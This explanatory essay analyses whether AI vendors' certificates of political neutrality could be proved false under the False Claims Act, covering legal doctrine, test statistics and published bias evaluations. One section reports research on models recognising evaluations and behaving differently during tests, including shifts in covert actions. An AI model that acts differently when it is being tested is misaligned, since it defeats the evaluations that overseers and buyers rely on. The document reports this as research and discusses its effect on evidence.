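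US courts take much of their approach to statements of opinion from *Omnicare* (2015), a Supreme Court securities case. Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued the company over alleged kickbacks, and investors claimed the statement had been untrue. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong.

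But the Court also held that a sincere opinion can mislead through what the speaker leaves out. A reasonable investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" expects the company to have made some meaningful inquiry. If the company never consulted a lawyer, or consulted one who disagreed, leaving that out may make the statement misleading. Bennett quotes the underlying idea that a person who gives an opinion may imply that "he does know facts which justify it". The company need not disclose every fact that points the other way, because people know that an opinion usually involves weighing conflicting evidence.

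Whether the imaginary supplier's claim of "reasonable efforts" is misleading would depend on what efforts an agency would reasonably expect. The agency would probably expect the supplier to have tested the chatbot on political questions and had someone read the results. If the supplier had only asked the chatbot whether it was neutral, leaving that out would be misleading. It probably would not be misleading to leave out one reviewer's dissent if five others had approved the chatbot.

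*Omnicare* does not bind courts in False Claims Act cases. *Omnicare* concerned a section of the Securities Act of 1933 that expressly covers misleading omissions and does not require investors to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The False Claims Act has no such wording on omissions, and plaintiffs must prove that the defendant acted knowingly. Appeals courts still cite *Omnicare* in these cases because they use the common law of fraud to interpret "false," and that law treats opinions similarly.

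### "We did not intend X"

The March and June drafts of the GSA clause would have barred contractors from intentionally encoding ideological judgments, and an agency could still ask for a statement that nobody did so intentionally. The law has long treated intent as a fact. In the English case *Edgington v. Fitzmaurice* (1885), about company directors who lied about why they wanted a loan, Lord Justice Bowen said that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion.

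The chatbot's outputs are weak evidence of whether anyone tried to make it favour a party. If 12 of 100 answers on tax policy favour the same party, an engineer may have wanted that result, or the training texts may have leaned that way without anyone noticing. Fina and Suzor expect contractors to argue that a bias was emergent or came from drift in the algorithm, and that no human caused it. Better evidence would be an instruction to favour the party, either in the system prompt or in the guidance given to the people who rated the model's answers during training. One such document could prove the statement false even if the chatbot had never given a slanted answer, because the attempt might have failed.

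A company's statement about its intent also raises the question of whose intent counts. Suppose an engineer secretly added the partisan instruction and the manager who signed the certificate didn't know. If "we" includes the engineer, the statement is false, but whether the company knew it was false is a separate question. A reseller that certifies that the developer had no partisan aim has even less evidence, because it is vouching for the intentions of people it may never have met.

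### "The model is neutral": must falsity be objective?

If "neutral" means that no answer ever takes a side, the statement is false for the same reason as one that uses "never". Most people would read it as an overall judgment about the model, and one slanted answer is only weak evidence against that judgment. US appeals courts, called circuits, disagree about when such a judgment can be false. Each circuit's rulings bind only the federal trial courts in its region, so the result may depend on where the plaintiff sues.

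The leading cases concern doctors. Medicare pays for hospice care if physicians certify, in their clinical judgment, that a patient is likely to die within six months. In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. AseraCare, Inc.* (2019), the government's medical expert reviewed patients' records and concluded that many had not been terminally ill. AseraCare's experts read the same records and disagreed. The government's expert changed his mind about some patients during the case, and testified that both his earlier and later opinions were accurate to a reasonable degree of certainty. The jury found false claims for 104 of 123 patients, but the trial judge then decided that the jury instructions had been wrong.

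The Eleventh Circuit agreed that a difference of opinion between reasonable doctors is not enough. It required an "objective falsehood", which could be shown, for example, by evidence that the doctor failed to study the patient's records or condition, did not believe the diagnosis, or reached a conclusion that no reasonable doctor could have drawn from the records. Each of these can be proved with verifiable facts. The court still sent the case back because the trial judge should have considered other evidence about how the company operated.

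Six months later, the Third Circuit rejected this standard in *Victoria Druding v. Care Alternatives* (Greenaway, 2020). Former employees of a New Jersey hospice company had hired an expert to review the records of 47 patients. The expert found that the records did not support 35% of the periods for which doctors had certified the patients. The company's expert thought that a reasonable doctor could have certified every patient. Judge Greenaway held that a jury should decide between the experts.

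Greenaway reasoned that the common law had long recognised that opinions can be false. He said the trial court had confused falsity with knowledge by demanding proof that a doctor had lied, although these are separate elements under the Act. He added that a claim can be "legally false" if it fails to meet the government's conditions for payment, regardless of what the doctor sincerely believed. He also addressed the worry that any company might face a fraud suit whenever the government found an expert who disagreed, answering that the knowledge requirement would protect honest companies.

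*Winter* was decided later the same month. Jane Winter, a nurse who managed care at a California hospital, alleged that the hospital had admitted 65 patients who did not need to be there and had billed Medicare almost $1.3 million for them in under two months. Laboratory tests had disproved some of the diagnoses. Bennett held that a plaintiff need not allege an objective falsehood, and that a medical opinion, like any other opinion, can be false if it is not honestly held or if it implies facts that do not exist.

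The courts may disagree less than their language suggests. Bennett saw no direct conflict with *AseraCare*, because hospice law deliberately defers to the doctor's judgment and the rule on hospital admissions does not. The employees' expert in *Care Alternatives* had said that any reasonable doctor would have agreed with him. That testimony, if a jury believed it, might have satisfied the Eleventh Circuit too. The courts do disagree about cases in which a plaintiff's only evidence is a credible expert's opinion.

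Suppose two political scientists read the same 100 chatbot answers on tax policy, and one finds a clear slant while the other finds none. In the Third Circuit, this disagreement could be enough to put the question of falsity before a jury. In the Eleventh, the supplier would argue that the plaintiff needs more, such as evidence that nobody tested the chatbot before the supplier signed the attestation or that the supplier's own staff thought it was biased. The plaintiff could reply that *AseraCare* rests on the special role of physicians in hospice law. This reply seems strong because nothing in M-26-04 gives a supplier's opinion of its own product similar weight.

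*AseraCare* also distinguishes a judgment from a report that someone has made it, which are easy to confuse when a company resells a model. The doctor tells the hospice that a patient is terminally ill, and the hospice tells Medicare that a doctor has made that judgment. If the imaginary supplier certifies that "the developer has evaluated the model and found it neutral", the certification can be wrong because the developer's judgment is unsound or because the developer never evaluated the model. Whether the evaluation took place is a matter of fact, and no court would treat it as a difference of opinion.

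### Later rulings on objective falsity

Jang's *The Doctor Knows Best* notes that the Supreme Court could have settled the disagreement in 2021 but declined to hear *Care Alternatives*. The Court's 2023 decision in *SuperValu* concerned knowledge, not falsity. Since then the dispute has shifted from medical opinions to unclear legal rules.

In *Streck v. Eli Lilly* (2025), a drug company argued that the prices it had reported to Medicaid were based on a reasonable reading of the law. The Seventh Circuit rejected this defence. According to Hogan Lovells, a law firm that favours the objective-falsity standard, the court inferred from *SuperValu* that whether a claim is false has one objective answer, and that the defendant's state of mind matters only to the element of knowledge. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in May 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *High Court Rejects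 Eli Lilly’s Challenge to $193 Million Award* (2026), the company argued in its petition that whistleblower suits are unconstitutional, so the refusal doesn't show what the justices think about falsity.

In March 2026, a divided Fourth Circuit panel ruled on a similar dispute in *United States ex rel. Deborah Sheldon v. Allergan Sales, LLC*, with Judge Berner (2026) writing the opinion. The law requires drug makers to tell Medicaid their "best price". A former manager alleged that Allergan gave two discounts on the same drug to different buyers along the supply chain but reported only the larger one. The trial judge had found the law ambiguous and dismissed the case. Sidley's *Fourth Circuit Highlights Tougher Path to Dismissal of FCA Cases Post-SuperValu* reports that the majority held a claim can be false even if the law behind it is unclear. The trial judge must now interpret the law and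 decide whether the reported prices were false under it.

The word "objective" means something different in these later cases. In *AseraCare*, an objective falsehood is a verifiable flaw in an opinion, and requiring one protects defendants. In *Streck* and *Sheldon*, an objective inquiry means that the judge decides what the rule requires and compares the claim with it. This helps plaintiffs, because a supplier's statement can be false even if it rests on a reasonable misreading of the rule, although the misreading may still bear on what the supplier knew.

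Defendants still have some support. The Fifth Circuit said in 2023 that opinions and scientific judgments "about which reasonable minds may differ cannot be false". Hogan Lovells also cites Justice Kavanaugh's remark at the *SuperValu* hearing that people normally call a legal view incorrect rather than false. But Berner's Fourth Circuit opinion has since reversed the trial judge's ruling in *Sheldon*, the firm's main example of a court that had kept the objective standard. The Fourth Circuit's position matters more to AI suppliers than that of most circuits because it covers Virginia and Maryland, where many federal contractors are based.

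### Is "neutral" too vague to be false?

A supplier could also argue that "neutral" has no settled meaning, so nobody can show that a claim of neutrality is false. An answer about a tax might be called neutral if it gives each party equal space, follows the evidence, or seems fair to readers from both parties. These standards can conflict. If most economists agree about the tax's effects, an answer that reports the consensus follows the evidence but does not give each party equal space. In 2008 the Fourth Circuit said that "imprecise statements" are not false under the Act, and defendants still quote the phrase.

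A supplier could draw an analogy to advertising law. In a dispute between two makers of pet supplements, the Second Circuit set aside an order against a company that had called itself the "#1 brand". The trial judge had found the slogan literally false, but the company argued that it could also reasonably be read as comparing the company's total sales with those of each rival brand. The appeals court held that the judge had not properly applied the test for literal falsity. The analogy is limited because advertising law separately allows liability for claims that are ambiguous but misleading.

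Courts often interpret unclear words. *AseraCare* discusses an earlier case, *Walker*, in which a clinic billed Medicare for services "incident to the service of a physician" when no doctor was in the building. The clinic argued that a doctor reachable by pager was enough and that the phrase was too vague for its claims to be false. The Eleventh Circuit held that a jury could find the claims false, because Medicare manuals, bulletins and seminars could show that people in the field understood the phrase to require a doctor on the premises.

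The same court later explained why *Walker* did not control the outcome in *AseraCare*. The phrase in *Walker* had two possible readings, only one of which could be correct, whereas "terminally ill" calls for a judgment on which competent doctors may differ even when they agree on what the words mean. "Neutral" raises both problems, because the parties may disagree about which standard it refers to, and two fair-minded readers who apply the same standard may still disagree about a particular answer.

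A contract can solve the first problem by choosing a standard. Bennett cites *Polukoff* (2018), in which the Tenth Circuit held that a doctor's certificate that a procedure was "reasonable and necessary" is false if the procedure did not meet the government's definition of those words. An agency could define a neutral model as one that takes a side in fewer than 2% of its answers to 500 listed questions. To solve the second problem, the contract must also specify who judges the answers, for example three reviewers who decide by majority. "The model is neutral" then becomes a claim about a rate, which leaves much less for experts to dispute.

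The official texts do not provide such a definition. Executive Order 14319 explains neutrality with words like "nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas", which raise the same questions, and the final GSA clause does not set out the principles. Without a definition, the argument from vagueness is strong for borderline cases, but it is weak if the supplier has told the model to support one party whenever a user mentions taxes, since that is not neutral under any of the three standards.

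### "The model will do X"

A supplier that makes a promise about the future implies that it intends to keep that promise. This implication can be false, although the promise itself is neither true nor false when the supplier makes it. Under the common-law doctrine of promissory fraud, the plaintiff must therefore show what the supplier intended when it made the promise.

In *United States ex rel. Lynn v. City of Detroit*, the Sixth Circuit applied the distinction in April 2026. Detroit had promised in its funding documents that it "agrees to comply" with federal requirements. The plaintiffs alleged that reports on its transport service for disabled people had measured punctuality against a 40-minute pickup window instead of the required 30 minutes. As Gibson Dunn explains, the court held that the city had made promises about future conduct, which could not support a false certification claim.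 The plaintiffs had not properly pleaded promissory fraud, and the court noted that it had never endorsed that theory in a False Claims Act case.

Proof of insincerity would usually come from what the supplier knew when it signed. If the supplier had written in an email, "we'll switch off the neutrality filter once we have the contract", that would be almost conclusive. More often, the plaintiff would have only a test result. Suppose the supplier's own test found a slant rate of 12%, and a week later it promised a rate below 2%. It may have planned to fix the chatbot before delivery. The evidence of insincerity is much stronger if it had no such plan and had assigned no engineer to the work.

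A forecast such as "We expect fewer than 2% of answers to take a side" is an estimate, and several appeals courts have held that an estimate can be false if the speaker knows that the facts do not support it. The supplier with the 12% test result would have trouble defending this forecast even if it intended to do its best.

Small changes of wording can turn a promise into a statement of fact. Detroit's documents included a present-tense certification from 2019, but it did not help the plaintiffs because the conduct they complained of happened earlier. If the imaginary supplier describes the chatbot as neutral in each monthly invoice, it makes a new statement of fact each time, whatever it promised in its bid.

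## What evidence would refute a claim about a model's outputs?

Suppose the supplier of the agency's chatbot drops the word "neutral" and instead certifies that "fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the chatbot's answers to political questions contain an unprompted partisan judgment." A failure is an answer that takes a party's side when the user did not ask for an opinion. The certificate covers political questions that the public sends in English to the version of the chatbot in service on the day of signing. Both the supplier and a critic can test this claim, but to support it the supplier needs far fewer failures in its tests than most people would expect, and to refute it the critic needs more than a few failures.

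### A test with 3,000 prompts

The tester draws 3,000 political questions at random from those the public has sent, asks the chatbot each one once, and counts the failures. If the answers are independent and the failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures is 0.999^3,000, or 4.97%, and it is smaller at any higher rate. A tester who sees no failures can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The rule of three approximates the upper 95% confidence bound as 3/n after n answers without a failure.

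To refute the claim, the tester needs more failures than chance could plausibly produce. A chatbot that fails at exactly the certified limit of 1 in 1,000 gives an average of 3 failures in 3,000 answers. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare events, it would give 12 or more failures about once in 14,000 such tests. If its true failure rate were below the limit, 12 failures would be even less likely.

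| Failures in 3,000 | Lowest plausible rate | Highest plausible rate | Chance of at least this many at a rate of 0.1% | Verdict on the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | just under 0.1% | 100% | Supported |
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.16% | 95% | Open |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 58% | Open |
| 7 | 0.11% | 0.44% | 3% | Refuted at the usual 5% threshold |
| 12 | 0.23% | 0.65% | 0.007% | Refuted |

Each plausible rate in the table is a one-sided 95% bound. A result of one to six failures neither supports nor refutes the certificate, and such results are common. If the chatbot's real rate is 0.05%, half the certified limit, 3,000 prompts will still produce at least one failure 78% of the time, leaving the supplier with a true certificate that its own test does not support. A critic has a similar problem if the real rate is 0.2%, twice the limit, because the test will reach the seven failures needed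 to refute the certificate only 39% of the time. A supplier that wants to tolerate one failure needs about 4,750 prompts.

### Fifty bad transcripts from a million answers

Fifty partisan transcripts attached to a complaint may impress a judge, but they would not refute the certificate if the chatbot answered a million political questions in that period, because the certificate allowed almost 1,000 failures. If someone read all million answers and found only these 50, the failure rate would be 0.005%, well below the certified limit. If nobody read them all, the transcripts establish only a minimum number of failures. Fifty failures in a random sample of 10,000 answers would be evidence against the certificate, because a chatbot at the certified limit would average about ten.

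Public arguments about bias often rely on selected answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) concluded that its models stay close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and show moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, replied with examples from ChatGPT. In one, the chatbot blamed the Republican majority for the 2025 government shutdown and the Republican minority for the 2013 shutdown. The group said its prompts were not emotionally charged. If so, the examples count against the idea that only emotionally charged prompts produce slanted answers, but they don't show how often calm prompts do.

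Hand-picked transcripts are useful for deciding what to test. If 40 of the plaintiff's 50 transcripts concern the same tax, an expert could test a random sample of questions about that tax and might also look for an instruction to the model that explains the pattern.

### Errors in grading

Testers often use another LLM to decide which answers contain a partisan judgment, because reading thousands of answers is slow. Suppose this grader catches every partisan answer but also wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If 0.1% of answers are partisan, 100,000 answers include 100 partisan ones and 99,900 clean ones. The grader flags all 100 partisan answers and 999 clean ones, so only about 9% of its 1,099 flags are correct.

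In the test of 3,000 prompts, the same grader would raise about 33 flags for a chatbot exactly at the limit, and only three of them would be real. A plaintiff who reported all 33 as failures would seem to have found eleven times the certified limit. Subtracting the 30 expected false alarms helps, but the actual number varies. Twelve real failures would be overwhelming evidence with a perfect grader. With this one they would be fairly weak evidence, because they would bring the total to about 42 flags, and a chatbot at the limit would reach 42 by chance about 7% of the time.

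The simplest remedy is for people to read every flagged answer, which takes an afternoon when there are 42. They should also read some of the unflagged answers, because a grader can miss failures. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, a run of 3,000 prompts with none flagged supports an upper limit of 0.125% on the failure rate, and the tester needs 3,750 prompts with none flagged to support a limit of 0.1%.

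Human readers disagree as well. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) found that two human graders agreed on 85% of cases in an evaluation similar to its own, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on 92%. Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), a test for the Washington Post, found that an automated classifier matched a reporter's judgment in 98% of cases. Even a 2% disagreement rate is 20 times the failure rate in the supplier's certificate. Much of the disagreement probably concerns borderline answers, so a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 needs a definition of failure narrow enough that readers almost never disagree about it.

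Two graders can also agree for the wrong reason, or apply the same rubric differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that staff looked into a gap between graders on 250 prompts and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed even though one of them, while polite and neutral, had not done what the user asked. A grader may also favour text that resembles its own. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used one Claude model to grade a model trained on another Claude model's answers, and treats its results as only directional for that reason.

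### Which questions the test asks

A test result applies only to the population tested. In October 2026, researchers at the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, states that Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. None of these answers would refute the supplier's certificate, because the certificate covers only unprompted judgments and the researchers demanded a choice.

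OpenAI replied that the researchers had used its developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. But a federal agency that builds its own chatbot on that interface also gets the model without ChatGPT's system prompt, so the study may describe the agency's chatbot better than a test of ChatGPT would.

The Washington Post's test is closer to the claim in the certificate. Schaul put more than two dozen questions on contested policies to several models, and 80% of the answers from OpenAI's model presented only left-leaning arguments. If those had been random questions from the public, this result would refute the certificate, since a chatbot at the certified limit has only a 2.5% chance of even one failure in 25 questions. But the academic researchers who wrote the questions chose hot-button issues, and Schaul limited each answer to 30 words. Anthropic objected that its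 model usually has more room for context, and OpenAI and Google could not reproduce the results for their own models. The word limit cannot fully explain the results, though, because Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers under the same limit.

A model's outputs also depend on the answer format and language. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave a standard political questionnaire to eight open-weight models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and similar details. Most models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format significantly changed a model's position. *Clash of Languages* (2026) also found that neutrality varies with the language of the prompt. A Spanish-speaking citizen's experience may therefore be weak evidence against a certificate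 for English questions, just as an English test is weak evidence of how the model will answer that citizen.

The rule of three assumes that prompts are independent as well as representative. Suppose the tester writes ten versions of each of 300 questions. If one version triggers a partisan answer, the others probably will too, so the 3,000 prompts carry less information than 3,000 separate questions. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the 3,000 prompts count as about 545. If none of them triggers a partisan answer, the test supports an upper limit of 0.55% on the rate of such answers, rather than 0.1%. Asking each question five times, as Schaul did, is a good way to check how consistent the answers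 are, but it adds little to the effective sample size.

### Repeated tests and new versions

Anyone who repeats a test enough times will probably get the result they want by chance. Suppose the chatbot's failure rate is exactly 0.1%, and a critic runs the 3,000-prompt test every week and will announce a refutation if a test produces at least seven failures. Each test has a 3% chance of doing so, and over 20 weeks the critic has an almost 50% chance of announcing at least one refutation. The supplier can also exploit repetition, because each test has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so 20 tests give a 64% chance of at least one failure-free result to put in the file.

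A tester who keeps asking questions until the model fails learns even less from that failure. A chatbot whose failure rate is at the certified limit will fail by the 400th question about a third of the time, so a failure within 400 questions is only weak evidence that the rate exceeds the limit.

Testers can avoid these problems if they fix the number of prompts and the pass mark in advance and report every run. If they have already run several tests, a crude correction is to multiply the probability of the result by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the probability for twelve failures rises from 0.00007 to 0.0014 and the probability for seven failures rises from 0.033 to 0.66, so only the twelve failures would still be strong evidence against the claim.

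A test result is evidence about the version tested, which may differ from the version the supplier certified. Suppose a supplier signs a certificate for its chatbot in March and later updates the chatbot. A tester finds no failures in 1,500 prompts before the update and 12 in 1,500 prompts after it, in August. The combined result refutes a claim about the whole period and gives reason to doubt an invoice that repeats the claim after the update, but it gives no reason to doubt a certificate about the day of signing. Changes between versions can be large enough to matter. On Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, run without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5 scored 94.9% and its successor 98.3%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model. A plaintiff who tested only the successor would overestimate the earlier model's even-handedness. The parties therefore also need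 proof of which version the tester used.

### Models that respond differently to a test

A clean test result supports the certificate only if the chatbot answers test questions as it answers real ones. Many models can tell the two apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined represent tests and ordinary use differently at some internal layers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when Berglund and colleagues asked frontier models to sort transcripts into tests and real use, the models performed well above chance.

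It is less clear how much this changes their behaviour. According to the same review, Abdelnabi and Salem altered the models' internal signal for being tested, and safety-relevant behaviour shifted by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model. When Schoen and colleagues added or removed reasoning about being tested, the models changed how often they took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues did something similar with open-weight reasoning models, but the answers changed little, if at all. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds that, in work by Nayan and colleagues, a model's ability to recognise a test varied independently of whether it acted on that recognition. None of these results quantifies the effect on political slant, so a supplier cannot simply subtract an allowance for it.

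Any tendency of a chatbot to be more careful during tests probably weakens good results more than bad ones. Twelve failures in a test would still refute the certificate, and the failure rate in real use would likely be even higher. Zero failures would be much weaker evidence. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also behave worse in a test, if it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. That excuse seems more plausible for an agent that deletes simulated files than for a chatbot that answers a tax question.

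Developers and evaluators already recognise that tests are less informative when a model can detect them and behave differently. One outside evaluator refused to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. When OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Researchers can sometimes suppress this change in behaviour. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activations until it behaved as it did with real users. But this requires access to the model's internals, which an agency buying a hosted service does not have. The agency would do better to have people grade the answers in a random sample of logged conversations with real users.

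### How developers measure political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political bias, and neither test measures the quantity in the supplier's certificate.

OpenAI's October 2025 test of political bias has about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and said that its GPT-5 models had reduced bias by about 30%. Charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

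A score of 0.1 could come from a few very biased answers or from many slightly biased ones, so it doesn't mean that 10% of answers failed. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so without a pass mark, nobody can say how many answers failed.

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That is a tenth of the rate in the supplier's certificate, but "all responses" includes recipes, computer code and homework. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses could be 1% of the political ones, ten times the certificate's rate. OpenAI's post does not give the size of the sample or the grader's false-alarm rate. Even with a perfect grader, OpenAI would need a sample of about 30,000 responses with no failures to support a rate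 below 0.01%.

*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an article from the same month, pointed out another weakness. OpenAI had begun with US English, although it acknowledged that bias can vary across languages and cultures. OpenAI partly answered this by saying that early results showed the same main kinds of bias in other regions. The later work on prompting languages gives some reason to doubt that the rates are also the same.

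Anthropic's test from November 2025 uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for one in favour of the Republican policy. A Claude model judges whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic used a system prompt for some models and not for others, so the test conditions differed. Anthropic published the prompts and the grading instructions, so a critic can rerun the test.

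Even-handedness also differs from the absence of partisan judgments. A model that wrote an equally fierce essay for each party would score 100%, and one that added the same partisan remark to both answers might also score well. Anthropic acknowledged that the test covers single answers rather than conversations, concentrates on US politics, weights every topic equally, and gives results that can vary between runs by more than the stated confidence intervals.

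Neither test is large enough for a claim about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Even if every prompt were independent and none failed, 500 prompts would support an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate, and 1,350 pairs would support one of 0.22%.

Scores have since risen, and in October 2026 Anthropic reported 99% for three newer models. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, looked for the number of pairs, the grader and the confidence interval behind that figure and found none of them (*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It*, 2026). The site ran 36 pairs of its own, and a grader from outside Anthropic passed two of the Claude models on 34 to 36 of them. That result is consistent with Anthropic's figure but hardly confirms it, because even 36 passes out of 36 are compatible with a failure rate of 8%.

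Independent tests that use other measures give quite different results. In the Washington Post's test, Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in 57% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in 43%, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI's model was the most slanted in that test. Researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology collected about 148,000 texts from six models on 107 issues before Sweden's 2026 election and found no clear preference for any party. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) singles out OpenAI's GPT for mostly neutral and balanced texts. The two results don't contradict each other, because the versions, tasks and countries differed, but a supplier and a plaintiff could each cite a respectable study.

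Another approach is to ask the public whether a model's answers seem slanted, as Westwood at Dartmouth and Hall at Stanford did with a representative sample of 10,000 Americans. Hall told Stanford Graduate School of Business that measuring perceptions gives policymakers "a way to start evaluating bias". This approach avoids a dispute over experts' definitions, though public opinion may change while the model stays the same. Federal policy does not specify which of these measures to use. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) finds that the executive order and the OMB memorandum do not clearly require a performance evaluation or explain how to do one, so certifiers have to name their own measure in the certificate.

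### Legal research tools sold as "hallucination-free"

Disputes over absolute claims about AI products began before the federal rules on neutrality. In 2023 and 2024, legal database publishers sold research assistants built with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and then gives them to an LLM along with the user's question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext claimed its product did not make up facts.

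*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested two products from Thomson Reuters and one from LexisNexis with more than 200 legal questions. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they could not drop the ones on which the tools did well. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it falsely asserted that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best and answered 65% accurately, compared with 42% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model tested for comparison.

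With about 200 questions, a measured rate of 17% has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way. A sample that size is far too small to test a claim of 1 in 1,000 if the true rate is near that limit, but a measured rate of 17% is more than enough to refute a claim of zero. It is harder to establish what the vendors had claimed. LexisNexis's slogan covered "linked legal citations". A link can lead to a real case while the answer misdescribes what the court decided, which Magesh and colleagues would count as a hallucination and LexisNexis might not. Magesh and colleagues observed that marketing materials often left the term undefined. A plaintiff would have to show that the buyer reasonably understood the slogan to cover such misdescriptions.

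Those percentages describe products from 2024. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reviews later research in which the rate of invented or false citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. In his own experiment, Demir gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several rulings it cited. In 1,670 of 5,314 cases, he removed the right ruling and offered "none of these" as an option. Six text-generating models chose a wrong ruling in 38% to 86% of those cases. He used mostly small, cheap models with little reasoning, so stronger ones might do better. He did not test the commercial legal products.

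Demir also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The problem therefore persists in practice, but this count, like the 50 transcripts, has no denominator. The error rate may be falling even as cases increase, because lawyers may be using AI much more.

### Statistical significance and "more likely than not"

Scientists often call a result significant if it would occur less than 5% of the time when the claim under test is true. In a civil case under the False Claims Act, the government must instead prove each element by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each is more likely true than not. The jury therefore has to decide how likely it is that the certificate is false given the evidence, which a significance test does not measure.

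A test result can meet the civil standard of proof without being statistically significant, or the reverse. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chatbot's failure rate is either just under 0.1%, which would make the certificate true, or 0.2%, which would make it false. A test of 3,000 prompts should then produce about three failures at the lower rate or six at the higher rate. Five failures are 1.6 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. If the other evidence left the two rates equally likely, five failures would raise the chance that the certificate is false to 61%, which is enough for a civil verdict. But the result would not be statistically significant, because five or more failures would occur 18% of the time at the lower rate.

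Now suppose the test gives seven failures, a statistically significant result, but years of clean audits had made the higher rate only 5% likely beforehand. Seven failures are about 6.4 times as likely at the higher rate, which raises the chance that the certificate is false to only about 25%. Twelve failures would raise it to 91%. Juries don't calculate like this, and the true rate needn't be one of these two, but the example shows why an expert's statement that a result is "significant at the 5% level" does not answer the legal question.

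The US Supreme Court has refused to make statistical significance a legal requirement in securities law, a related field. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors complained that a company had not disclosed reports that users of its cold remedy had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Court held unanimously that they could still matter to a reasonable investor, partly because doctors and regulators act on such evidence.

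The burden of proof also matters when a test is inconclusive. If the tester finds two failures in 3,000, the supplier does not have to prove that its certificate is true, because the burden is on the plaintiff to prove it false.

### Statistical sampling in False Claims Act cases

Courts have debated sampling mostly in healthcare cases, where a company may have sent Medicare tens of thousands of bills and having a doctor review them all would be too expensive. The government has an expert review a random sample, then extrapolates the share of false bills to the rest. Judges have generally been more willing to accept this as a way to calculate damages than as proof that the unexamined bills were false.

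In *United States ex rel. Martin v. Life Care Centers of America* (2014), a federal judge in Tennessee allowed the government to use statistical sampling to prove both liability and damages under the False Claims Act. The government accused a chain of nursing homes of billing for therapy that patients did not need. It wanted to use a sample of 400 admissions to prove its case about more than 54,000. The company argued that each patient was different. The judge found nothing in the Act that rules out sampling and left the jury to decide how much weight the sample deserved. The company settled in 2016 for $145 million.

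Other judges have rejected sampling. In *United States ex rel. Michaels v. Agape Senior Community*, a South Carolina judge required proof for each claim because the patients' records still existed and each claim turned on a medical judgment, although the whistleblowers estimated that a full review would cost at least $16 million. The Fourth Circuit agreed to consider whether sampling was allowed, but in 2017 it declined to decide because the answer depended on the facts of the case. In a hospice case, *United States ex rel. Wall v. Vista Hospice Care* (2016), a Texas judge rejected sampling as proof of falsity for much the same reason as the South Carolina judge.

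In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), a dispute about unpaid wages, the Supreme Court held that the use of samples as evidence depends on how reliably they prove the particular element at issue. It declined to adopt a general rule for or against them.

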